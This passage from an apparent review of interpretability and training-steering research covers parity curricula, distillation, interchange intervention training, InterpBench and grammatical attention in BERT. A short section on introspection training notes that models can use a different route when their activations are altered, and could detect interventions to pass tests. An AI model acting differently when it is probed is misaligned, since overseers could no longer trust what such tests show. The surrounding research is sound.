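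During the biased stage, the network learned to classify biased inputs, but its error on uniform inputs stayed at one half. The biased data contain almost no examples with a roughly equal mix of $+1$ and $-1$, so this stage barely trained the network on such examples. Its error on uniform inputs fell quickly once training switched to them. The biased stage had therefore taught the network something useful for the target task, even though its score on that task had not improved during that stage.

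The paper also proves that a two-stage curriculum can learn the parity in a number of computations whose exponent on $d$ does not grow with $k$, whereas the exponent in the known lower bound for gradient methods on uniform data does. The curriculum takes roughly $d^3k^8$ computations with a loss chosen to suit the proof, and $d^{19}$ with a more common one. Because these exponents are so large, the theorem is mainly of interest when many bits are relevant.

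### Staircases

The bias also helps with what comes after the first few bits. Write each bit as $x_i = m + z_i$, where $z_i$ has mean zero. For three relevant bits,

$$x_1x_2x_3 = m^3 + m^2(z_1 + z_2 + z_3) + m(z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3) + z_1z_2z_3.$$

With uniform bits, $m = 0$ and only the last term is left. Biasing the bits adds terms for single bits and pairs, so a network can learn the single-bit terms first and build up to the triple.

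Functions with this structure are called staircases. They are sums of nested products, such as $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$, in which each product extends the one before. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes biased inputs as turning a parity into a staircase, and cites a proof by Abbe and co-authors that staircases take far fewer examples to learn than a single product of the same size. In related work, parities are said to have a large "leap". The term fits the case of uniform inputs, where there is no lower step to start from and the network has to find all the relevant bits together.

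### Changing only the order of the data

A curriculum that introduces new kinds of example changes both the content and the order of training. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) separated the two in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. In their data, a small share $\rho$ of the inputs are biased and the rest are uniform. Standard training draws from the whole mixture throughout, while the curriculum starts with only the biased inputs and then uses the whole mixture. The biased inputs can be picked out by counting the $-1$s in each input, without knowing which bits are relevant.

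For a fixed number of relevant bits, a network trained with the curriculum learns the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$. If $k$ is at least 6 and $\rho$ is sufficiently far below about $1/d^3$, standard training of any fully connected network of similar size stays close to chance for that many steps, because the biased examples are too rare to affect the average gradient much. When $\rho$ is about $1/d^4$, standard training needs at least on the order of $d^2$ steps. The theorem proves a delay but doesn't rule out eventual learning. The lower bound assumes that random noise is added to the gradients, since nobody knows how to prove such a bound for ordinary gradient descent.

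For 100 bits, $1/d^4$ is one example in a hundred million, but the curriculum also helped in experiments where biased examples were much more common. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on a five-bit parity among 100 bits, using ten seeds per setting. Standard training took more steps as the share of biased examples fell, while the number of steps with the curriculum stayed the same. The curriculum hurt when half the data were biased, and it made no difference to the number of examples needed when the biased inputs had a mean of only 0.02.

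The benefit depended on the target as well. The researchers tried three sums of two products:

- For $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$, the curriculum helped. The second product needs only one more bit than the first.
- For $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5 + \tfrac12 x_6x_7 \cdots x_{11}$, it helped with the first product only.
- For $\tfrac12(x_1x_2 + x_1x_2 \cdots x_6)$, it hardly helped. The shorter product is probably easy to learn anyway, and the longer one then requires four new bits at once.

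Cornacchia and Mossel give a sharper example of a first stage that teaches the wrong thing. In what they call a Hamming mixture, the label is the parity of one set of bits when few bits are $+1$, and of a completely different set when many are. If few bits are $+1$ in the first stage, the network learns the first set, which doesn't help it find the second. They prove that every curriculum with a fixed number of stages ending on uniform inputs fails on some Hamming mixture. They suspect that shifting the bias gradually would work, but have not proved it.

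### A teacher that is only partly trained

The first stage can also change the labels instead of the inputs. In distillation, a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network, which is usually larger and fully trained. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* that a partly trained teacher can be more useful than a fully trained one.

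Their task had six relevant bits out of 100. The teacher, with 50,000 hidden units, stayed near chance for almost ten million steps and then learned the task over about a million more. The researchers saved copies of it at the beginning, middle and end of this transition. Each student had only 100 hidden units and learned from one copy for a million steps, then from the fully trained teacher. Only students that began with the middle copy reached 100% accuracy.

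A teacher that has mastered the task reproduces the labels, which carry no information about individual bits. But halfway through the transition, its outputs correlated much more strongly with each of the six relevant bits than with the others. The teacher's mistakes were informative in much the same way as biased data. The researchers also sharpened the teacher's outputs into almost definite yes-or-no answers, so that the student couldn't benefit from graded levels of confidence. The early and late copies also serve as controls for the extra stage of training itself.

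According to the paper's theorem, a student whose width is about $2^k$ needs roughly $2^k d^2/\epsilon^2 + k^3$ examples to reach a loss of $\epsilon$ when it also learns from one well-chosen intermediate copy of the teacher, ignoring logarithmic factors. With only the final teacher, it needs at least about $d^{k-1}$ examples, or $1/\epsilon^2$ if that is smaller, where $\epsilon$ also measures how close the teacher is to perfect. For six relevant bits out of 100 ($k = 6$, $d = 100$), $2^k d^2$ is 640,000 and $d^{k-1}$ is ten billion. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures only indicate how far apart the two numbers of examples can be.

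### Hints that disappear in stages

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) supplies the intermediate steps directly. The target is the parity of 12 of the 25 input bits, and a random 10% of the labels are flipped. Alongside the 25 bits, the network receives 11 hints. The first hint is the first relevant bit, the second is the product of the first two, and so on.

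With all the hints present, the label is the last hint multiplied by the twelfth relevant bit, which is easy to learn. The next stage replaces the last hint with a random bit, so the network must compute the missing value from the tenth hint and the eleventh relevant bit. Each further stage removes another hint, until none are left. A network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units learned the parity this way, but training without hints for the same total number of steps failed. The comparison used only three seeds per condition.

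The order of the stages was not essential, since the network also learned when each batch came from a stage picked at random. Ordering did help in the biased-input experiments, but it helped most when easy examples were rare. Here, easy examples made up most of the data because eleven of the twelve stages included at least one useful hint.

These methods differ in how much their designer must already know. Sorting inputs by their number of $-1$s requires no knowledge of the answer. Distillation requires a larger network that has already solved the problem. Writing the hints requires knowing the hidden set, so hints are useless for discovering an unknown parity. That limitation matters less for steering, because a researcher who wants a network to learn a particular algorithm usually knows its intermediate steps.

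### Where the proofs stop

All of the theorems concern independent bits and a known form of target, and most of them simplify the training as well.

| First stage | Network in the proof | Main simplifications of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform bits) | Two layers, special starting weights | Batches of about $d^k$ examples |
| Biased bits, then uniform bits | Two layers | First layer trained for one step, then the second layer |
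| Biased bits from a shared dataset | Two layers, first-layer weights start at zero | First layer trained alone, then the second; a special loss |
| Partly trained teacher | Two layers | Two separate phases; large batches |
| Hints removed in stages | One attention head and a fixed MLP | Weights rounded to whole numbers after each stage |

Many of these assumptions probably only make the proofs easier. Abbe and colleagues trained all layers at once in their experiments, and Panigrahi and colleagues used batches of a single example. The fixed MLP in the last row is a more serious limitation. The proof uses a simplified transformer whose MLP already turns a count into its parity, so the attention head only has to learn which positions to add up. Each stage adds one relevant position, and the final network is correct on every possible input. The theorem explains how a network could find the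 hidden set in stages, but doesn't cover how it would learn to compute parity from those bits.

For language, which has no short list of relevant bits, the evidence is experimental. Panigrahi and colleagues trained BERT-style models to fill in missing words, using sentences from an artificial grammar and, separately, text from Wikipedia and books. In both cases, the teacher's loss fell rapidly for a period, during which the teacher relied most on nearby words. On the artificial grammar, the best intermediate copy of the teacher came from this period. Students taught by a series of copies reached higher accuracy in both settings, and on the artificial grammar they made more use of distant words. This fits the idea that students learn short-range patterns first, but a student further along in its training might look the same. The results are therefore better evidence that the copies speed up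 learning than that they change the final algorithm.

Outside parity, it is also hard to predict which first stage will help. In *The Detour Advantage*, Ye and Bahlous-Boldi let very small transformers switch between 20 related tasks, such as sorting and reversing a sequence. Compared with training on each task separately, switching improved results on 16 tasks and worsened them on 4, and average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 51.3%. They report no reliable way to predict which switches will help. For parity, the covariance formula predicts this before training begins.

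A second set of tests by Tsilivis and colleagues is the nearest link to the permutation experiments. In these tests, transformers tracked a running state over 15 to 25 steps. Some models kept a running total that wraps around at a fixed number, like a clock, and others tracked permutations of three objects. Training on the final answer alone failed, but training the models to write out every intermediate state worked, and removing those states in stages often produced models that gave the answer directly. In a comparison on three of the running-total tasks, about a third of runs succeeded when the earliest states were removed first, and none did when the latest were removed first.

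Most of these transformers had only four layers, so they could not have been performing one step per layer. Models that had learned to answer directly were much less likely to stay accurate when the inputs contained a different mix of symbols than the training data did. The researchers suspect that the MLP struggles to learn to combine many inputs reliably at once, which their theorem assumes it can do. When they instead trained a single model on a random mixture of the stages, with a marker for the required answer length, it could answer directly or write out its steps, and it handled unfamiliar inputs better when it wrote them out.

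## Training the hidden layers to follow a chosen algorithm

Tsilivis and colleagues gave networks the intermediate steps of a known algorithm as extra inputs. Researchers can instead build those steps into the loss, to train the hidden layers to carry them out. The simplest version is an auxiliary loss that trains a layer to encode an intermediate quantity, such as the parity of the state in a permutation task. But a network doesn't always use the information in its layers, so this loss can fall without any change in how the network reaches its answer. Interchange intervention training (IIT) also trains the network to use the quantity.

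### Swapping one step of a computation

IIT grew out of a test for networks that have already finished training. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A person might add the first two and then add the third. As a causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others, this algorithm is

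$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = S + z.$$

The researcher picks some hidden units that might hold the partial sum and aligns $S$ with them. The test also needs two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6). It then has four steps:

1. Run the causal model on the source, which gives $S = 9$.
2. Run the causal model on the base, but with $S$ set to 9. The output is $9 + 3 = 12$, whereas the base would normally give 6 and the source 15.
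3. Run the network on the source and save the activations of the aligned units.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the aligned units with the saved activations, and check whether the output is 12.

Wrong answers also help show what the units carry. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and 15 would suggest that the units carry all three numbers. If they carried only one of the first two numbers, the output would be 9.

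This is activation patching in which the causal model gives an exact prediction for every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same output. If they do so on every possible swap, the algorithm is a "causal abstraction" of the network.

Ordinary networks may not match any such algorithm neatly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the test to GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. Between layers 5 and 11, the three causal models that first add two of the numbers each reached only intermediate accuracy. The network seemed to move gradually from separate numbers to a total, without a layer at which it had added exactly two of them.

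### Turning the test into a loss

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, used the same swaps to train networks. Let $\mathcal{C}_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the causal model's output on base $b$ when $S$ has the value it takes on source $s$, and let $\mathcal{N}_{H \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output after the matching swap in the aligned units $H$. The added loss is

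$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathcal{C}_{S \leftarrow s}(b),\; \mathcal{N}_{H \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

The swapped activations come from a run of the same network, so the gradient flows back through both the base run and the source run. Training therefore adjusts the weights that produce the partial sum as well as those that use it.

A tiny example shows how this can change a mechanism without changing any ordinary answer. The network has to output "true" only when two inputs, $x$ and $y$, are both 1. It has two hidden units,

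$$h_1 = 0.45x + 0.05y, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x + 0.5y,$$

and outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. This is correct for all four inputs. The causal model aligns $h_1$ with $x$ alone and $h_2$ with $y$ alone. If $h_1$ comes from the input (1, 0) and $h_2$ from (0, 1), both units stand for a 1 and the answer should be "true". But $0.45 + 0.5$ is only 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, which gives an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. After Geiger and colleagues made one IIT update on a failing swap, interchange accuracy rose to 100% and the four ordinary answers stayed the same. No ordinary input can produce the failing combination of activations, so the usual task loss could not have tested it.

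If the IIT loss is zero on every pair of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. Most tasks have far too many pairs to check them all. *PLOT* (2026) points out that high accuracy on a sample of pairs supports the match on those pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction.

### Results on unfamiliar inputs

Geiger and colleagues tried IIT on a task where each image contains four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is at the top right if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right if it is 7 to 9. The training images excluded certain digits from certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 from the top right, but the test images included digits in those positions.

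The causal model had one variable for each digit, and the researchers aligned each variable with the matching quarter of an early layer in an image network.

| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Auxiliary loss for reading each digit from its quarter | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| IIT and the auxiliary loss | 96.01% | 96.64% |
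| Extra images made by swapping quarters | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.09% | 16.88% |

The auxiliary loss alone did not change test accuracy. It trained the layer to make the digits readable, but did not directly train the rest of the network to treat them the same way wherever they appeared.

In the main version of IIT, a swap could move activations from one position to another, for example from the top-left digit into the bottom-right quarter. Without these swaps (last row of the table), interchange accuracy on the training images was 99.47%, yet the network failed almost completely on the test. Swaps between positions create the missing combinations inside the network, much as the extra images create them in the input. Most of the improvement probably came from these new combinations, since aligning each variable with its own units did not produce it alone.

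The difference between mechanism and behaviour is clearer in a language task. A pretrained BERT model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The causal model had a single intermediate variable, the logical relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. When BERT was trained on extra sentences, its answers were perfect but its interchange accuracy was very low. IIT brought both measures close to 100%. The low score without IIT shows only that the chosen units didn't act as the causal model's variable. The model may still have computed the relation.

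Aligning the variable with BERT's earliest layers lowered accuracy, while aligning it with layer 6 or later worked well. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which used IIT to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, likewise notes that different alignments can give different results.

IIT was much less successful on a third task, in which a network had to turn a written command into a series of moves on a grid. On commands requiring an unfamiliar direction of travel, accuracy was 0% with standard training, 0.26% with IIT and 14.72% with IIT plus an auxiliary loss. For unfamiliar lengths, the figures were 5.72%, 10.20% and 25.82%.

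### When the network uses another route

The main objection to IIT is that a network can satisfy the alignment loss and still compute its answer partly in another way. IIT swaps only the aligned units, so it leaves the other units largely unconstrained. In the addition example, one unaligned unit could add $x$ to the output while another subtracted it. The two would cancel in every ordinary run and in every swap of $S$, so the network would score 100% even though changing either unit alone would change its answer.

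Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *InterpBench* that this problem occurs in practice. They trained small transformers with IIT until interchange accuracy reached 100%, then swapped the activations of attention heads and MLPs outside the intended algorithm. These swaps often changed the output.

Their remedy, Strict IIT, adds a loss for each unaligned component $U$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathcal{N}_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

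where $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. Swapping an unaligned component should leave that answer unchanged. After this training, components outside the algorithm had little effect and those inside it had a large one.

The researchers also checked the networks with interventions not used in training. When they replaced each component's activations with their average, only the intended components affected the output. When they set activations to zero, some unintended components did too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not entirely follow the intended algorithms, but zeroing is also widely thought to be an unreliable test. One likely reason for the different results is that strict IIT allows an unaligned component to add a constant to the computation, and setting the component to zero removes that constant.

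InterpBench is a collection of 86 such transformers, built to test methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. For 85 of them, the intended algorithm came from Tracr, a tool that converts short programs directly into transformer weights. Tracr's networks are poor test cases because most of their weights and activations are zero. Strict IIT produced networks with the same circuits but much more ordinary weights. The remaining transformer has a simplified version of a circuit, previously found in GPT-2, that identifies who receives something in a sentence.

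Because the circuits were known, the researchers could score the search methods against them. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, outperformed a method that learns which components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown which was better. However, each InterpBench network is very small and performs only one task. The known circuit also specifies which heads and MLPs matter and what they should pass on, but not how each one computes its result.

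### Natural runs and altered runs

A network might also pass these tests by using the intended route when someone swaps its activations and a different route the rest of the time. A related experiment with language models gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their own internal values, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. After ordinary training on correct reports, the models' reports closely matched the real values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the activation with a different number while the model was running, reports about neurons in late layers generally did not reflect the new number unless the word was near the end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information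 correlated with it, a failure the paper calls "causal bypass".

Adding a loss that penalizes incorrect reports of replaced values fixed most of the problem. It also improved reports of natural values, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text such as Bengali. Tang and colleagues require a model to do well on both natural and replaced values, because a model could do well on replaced values alone by detecting that something unusual had happened.

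The models passed both tests but still handled natural and replaced values differently. Different but overlapping sets of attention heads carried the two kinds of value, and some heads attended to the relevant word mainly when there had been an intervention. A network trained with IIT could similarly learn to treat swaps differently, so tests on new inputs and with new kinds of intervention are still necessary.

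Another objection is that high interchange accuracy may not show that a network has learned the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated functions to find the algorithm's variables in the hidden layers. In their experiments, such functions reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all, so the functions themselves were in effect performing the computation.

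This is a serious problem when researchers use very flexible functions to analyse finished networks. It is less serious for IIT as Geiger and colleagues used it, because they chose the aligned units before training and had no complicated function to adjust afterwards. Both uses share a narrower limitation, since interchange accuracy compares only the final outputs, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes. In the addition example, it can't distinguish a network that adds $x$ and $y$ from one that looks up their sum in a memorised table, as long as both put the result in the same place.

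### The cost of knowing the algorithm first

IIT requires a causal model, a choice of units and the correct output after every swap. A short program can supply all the outputs for arithmetic or permutations, but nobody can write one for most of what a language model does. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts IIT with a method in which a learner predicts the effects of interventions without receiving a causal model. This method doesn't require knowing the algorithm, but it is a way to learn how a network is organised rather than to choose its organisation.

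The researcher doesn't always need to specify every step. In the BERT experiment, specifying one intermediate variable was enough, and training determined how the network computed it. A partial specification takes less work but gives the researcher less control over the mechanism.

### Getting a transformer to take one step per layer

A small informal experiment tried to obtain the sequential algorithm without any loss on hidden activations. Its first task used chains of plus and minus signs, such as

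$$a = +1,\quad b = -a,\quad e = +b,\quad f = +e,\quad d = -f,$$

with the statements in shuffled order. The network had to give the value of one letter. Working through the chain gives $d = +1$, but so does counting the minus signs to find their parity. The network quickly learned this shortcut, which needs only one layer.

The experimenter then switched to combining six symmetries of a triangle, where the order matters. This ruled out a simple count, but networks still avoided the sequential algorithm when training followed the usual practice of scoring the prediction of every token. Several changes helped:

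- Scoring only the final answer led ordinary transformers to learn a partly sequential algorithm, though not with every seed. The experimenter suspects that this freed the other positions to store intermediate results.
- Using the same weights in every layer made the sequential algorithm much easier to learn, but only when training scored the final answer alone.
- Making longer problems more common, in proportion to the square of their length, helped ordinary transformers.
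- Once a network had learned the sequential algorithm, switching back to scoring every token didn't remove it.

To check the result, the experimenter compared two eight-layer transformers. One trained on the final answer first and then on every token, and the other trained on every token throughout. The experimenter then applied the output layer to the hidden activations of both networks. This decoded the intermediate results roughly in order through the layers of the first network, but never did better than chance in the second. Erasing the activations at the layer where the sequential algorithm would need them ruined the first network's accuracy but not the second's. Erasing them only in later layers harmed neither network's accuracy.

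This is good evidence that the first network relied on intermediate results, though it seems to have combined some of the steps. The experimenter's conclusion that the second network had memorised a table of all 46,656 combinations is less certain. It may instead have learned the associative algorithm, which Li and colleagues found for permutations of three objects, the same group as the symmetries of a triangle. That algorithm combines actions in growing groups, so six actions take only three rounds, and the second network's answer began to appear at layer 3. The write-up gives no success rates across seeds, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

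### Learning from another network's layers

A researcher who can't write down an algorithm may still have a network that performs the task well. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, used one network as a guide for another with a different architecture. Their method, guidance, adds a loss for the difference between the two networks' layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(A_i, G_i)\big),$$

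where $A_i$ and $G_i$ hold the activations of matching layers in the target and the guide for a batch of inputs. The guide's weights stay fixed. To calculate the similarity score, CKA (centred kernel alignment), the researchers first compute how similar each layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. After centring, this gives two tables of similarities, $K$ and $L$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}.$$

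The score is 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other, even if the two layers use completely different units. Guidance therefore trains the target to group inputs as the guide does, without specifying what any unit should compute or how later layers should use the result.

The researchers called a target "untrainable" if ordinary training gave poor results even after tuning. They tested both trained guides and guides with random weights:

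| Target network and task | Accuracy alone | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer fully connected network, images | 1.65% | 7.50% | 13.10% |
| Wide fully connected network, images | 34.09% | 43.01% | 39.47% |
| Deep convolutional network without shortcut connections, images | 70.02% | 78.91% | 68.17% |
| Recurrent network, copying a sequence | 14.35% | 23.27% | 42.56% |
| One-layer transformer, parity | 71.98% | 78.49% | 70.38% |

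For images, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

The deep fully connected network and the copying network did best with untrained guides. These guides had not learned an algorithm, so they could only transfer tendencies built into their architecture, such as the way a convolutional network groups images before training. The MIT EECS article *Guided learning lets “untrainable” neural networks realize their potential* reports that copying an untrained network's outputs failed completely.

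Two further tests suggest that the deep fully connected network mainly needed a better starting point. The network still did not overfit (fit the training images at the expense of new ones) when the guide was removed after only 150 training steps. It also did not overfit when the guide received random noise instead of the images, though the training loss was higher.

Some results suggest that guidance transfers more than this. Subramaniam and colleagues guided two fully connected networks, one with a convolutional network and the other with an image transformer. The overlap between the two networks' errors resembled the overlap between their guides' errors. The convolutional target and the parity transformer also improved only with trained guides, so what those guides had learned must have mattered.

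Even for parity, though, the target probably didn't learn the guide's algorithm. The guide was a recurrent network that read up to 50 bits one at a time and was always correct. The target, a one-layer transformer, can't perform 50 successive steps in a single pass, and its accuracy remained far below the guide's. It may have learned some useful features from the guide and combined them differently. Similar activations and errors aren't enough to identify the target's algorithm, because they don't show which activations determine its answers. Swapping activations, as in IIT, would be a more direct test.

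## Grammar in language models: suppressing an attention pattern, and training on formal languages first

Researchers don't have a complete algorithm for predicting English text that they could build into a loss, but they can still steer parts of how a language model handles grammar. One experiment changed how strongly a model's attention followed the grammatical links between words. Others changed the training data, either to favour one grammatical rule over another or to train the model on sequences of brackets before training it on text.

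### Attention that follows grammatical links

BERT is a masked language model, which means it is trained to predict hidden tokens (15% of the text) from the words on both sides. Many useful clues come from words grammatically linked to the missing one. In "builds ugly nests", for example, "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds".

In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in one kind of grammatical link, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure (SAS) in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. To measure it, they find the word with which each word shares the strongest attention in a given head, and check whether the two are grammatically linked. They use the best head for each kind of link and calculate the share of all links found.

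They trained BERT from three seeds and tracked this score alongside BLiMP, a grammar test. Each BLiMP item is a pair of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5.

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. SAS appeared abruptly during this fall and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and soon afterwards the BLiMP score jumped. Both changes were still abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures instead of counting right and wrong answers.

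This order of events fits the idea that grammatical ability depends on SAS, but it doesn't prove it. Chen and colleagues also found that, among 25 public BERT models that differed only in their seeds, those with more SAS did no better on BLiMP, which is a reason to doubt the idea.

### Rewarding or penalising the pattern

To test the dependence directly, they added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h,\ell} \alpha^{(h,\ell)}_{ij} + \max_{h,\ell} \alpha^{(h,\ell)}_{ji}.$$

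Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in missing words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that an automatic parser marked as depending on word $x_i$, and $\alpha^{(h,\ell)}_{ij}$ is the attention between words $i$ and $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words and suppresses SAS, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. Because the term uses the largest value over all heads and layers, moving the pattern to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty.

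The table gives the average results of three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the models received some further training.

| SAS during training | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
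| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Permanent suppression prevented the usual jump in grammatical ability. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, the suppressed models almost caught up on GLUE, but their BLiMP score did not recover. That score was still better than chance, so the models had learned some grammar without much SAS.

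Permanent promotion lowered the loss early in training but made it much worse later. It did not improve BLiMP scores at 100,000 steps, and the small lead at 300,000 is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that SAS may only need to pass some threshold for grammatical ability to appear. This would also explain why models with more SAS were no better at grammar.

One objection is that the penalty also makes it harder for the network to move information between linked words at all, which would probably damage grammar whether or not specialised heads matter. A useful control would penalise attention between the same number of unlinked words at similar distances, but the paper doesn't report one. Chen and colleagues accept that they may have changed something closely related to SAS rather than SAS itself. Temporary suppression changed when SAS appeared, but grammatical ability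 still came after it, which is their best evidence that the two are connected.

### The alternative strategy and critical periods

When SAS was suppressed, the loss began to fall quickly at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues infer that these models were learning a different strategy, which normally competes with SAS.

To find out what it was, the researchers hid one word in snippets of different lengths and measured how well the models predicted it. The suppressed models improved on the longest snippets first, then on shorter and shorter ones. Their attention was also less concentrated on nearby words. The researchers conclude that the models were using the general content of a long stretch of text, somewhat as if its words were in no particular order. How the models processed this information remains unknown.

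If the two strategies compete, a model might benefit from learning the alternative before SAS takes over. Chen and colleagues therefore penalized SAS early in training and then removed the penalty. After 3,000 steps of suppression, SAS appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower (1.75 against 1.77). They had chosen that duration because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit a little. The advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

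Longer suppression had the opposite effect, delaying and weakening the rise in SAS until there was no clear rise. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty was removed at around 6,000 steps, while the alternative strategy was forming.

This looks like a critical period, a stretch of training after which a network can no longer easily learn something it missed. Chen and colleagues take the idea from a 2018 paper by Achille, Rovere and Soatto, but they are inconsistent about whether they found one. In the main text, they say that the alternative strategy's arrival seems to end a critical period. In one appendix, they say that these phases would not count because models learn SAS as soon as training permits it, and in another they say that the critical period "does not continue to hold at scale".

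I think the results support only the more limited claim that the timing of the intervention mattered for at least 50,000 steps after release. The pattern was the same when the researchers tested every model exactly that long after release, so the late-released models didn't simply have too little time to learn. The table for 300,000 steps includes only the models released at 3,000 steps, which had never lost the ability to learn SAS. It shows that the benefit of early suppression fades, but not whether models released too late would eventually recover.

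Early suppression may also have left a lasting difference. At the end of training, the briefly suppressed models' average scores had converged with those of ordinary models, and their hidden activations were about as similar to those of ordinary models as two ordinary models' are to each other. But their predictions for individual words still differed from those of ordinary models more than two ordinary models' predictions differ from each other.

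### Which auxiliary to move

SAS is a pattern of attention, and two models with the same pattern could still follow different rules. A task called question formation allows a more direct test of rules. The network receives a statement and has to turn it into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front:

- "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

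The network could get this right with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or with the hierarchical rule of English, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions when a clause separates the subject from its verb. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

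Linguists care about this example because children rarely seem to make the linear mistake. They have long debated whether children's experience alone could teach them the right rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained neural networks on the task in 2018, using questions that fit both rules. Later researchers mostly attributed the choice of rule to the architecture, the training objective or the length of training.

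Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the training data instead. Their transformers learned a second task, repeating a statement. Some statements were right-branching, with extra clauses at the end, as in the first example above. Others were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the second. The researchers changed the mix of these statements but kept the questions the same, so both rules always fitted the question data perfectly.

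They trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each main mix. Every network scored 100% on new questions of the familiar kind. Questions that separate the rules showed that no network learned the hierarchical rule unless it had seen centre-embedded statements. When all the statements were centre-embedded, most networks learned it.

This is a clear example of steering, because repeating a statement doesn't show which auxiliary to move in a question. Qin and colleagues argue that the statements matter because the networks also had to predict them word by word. In a right-branching sentence, a verb's subject is nearby, so the network can work out the verb's form from the words just before it. In "my unicorn that the dogs do like does move", the nearest noun to "does" is the plural "dogs", so the network must track which subject belongs to which verb to choose "does" over "do". A network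 that has learned this already has much of what it needs to find the main auxiliary.

The same overall effect appeared in a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present. In this task, the linear rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, and the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject. As the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%, most seeds came to follow the hierarchical rule.

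In the tense task, sentences such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", where both verbs have the same subject, favoured the hierarchical rule more strongly than sentences such as "The keys that the bear uses are on the table". This fits the explanation less well, because the second kind nests one subject and verb inside another pair and so would seem to need a tree more. For questions, both kinds worked about equally well.

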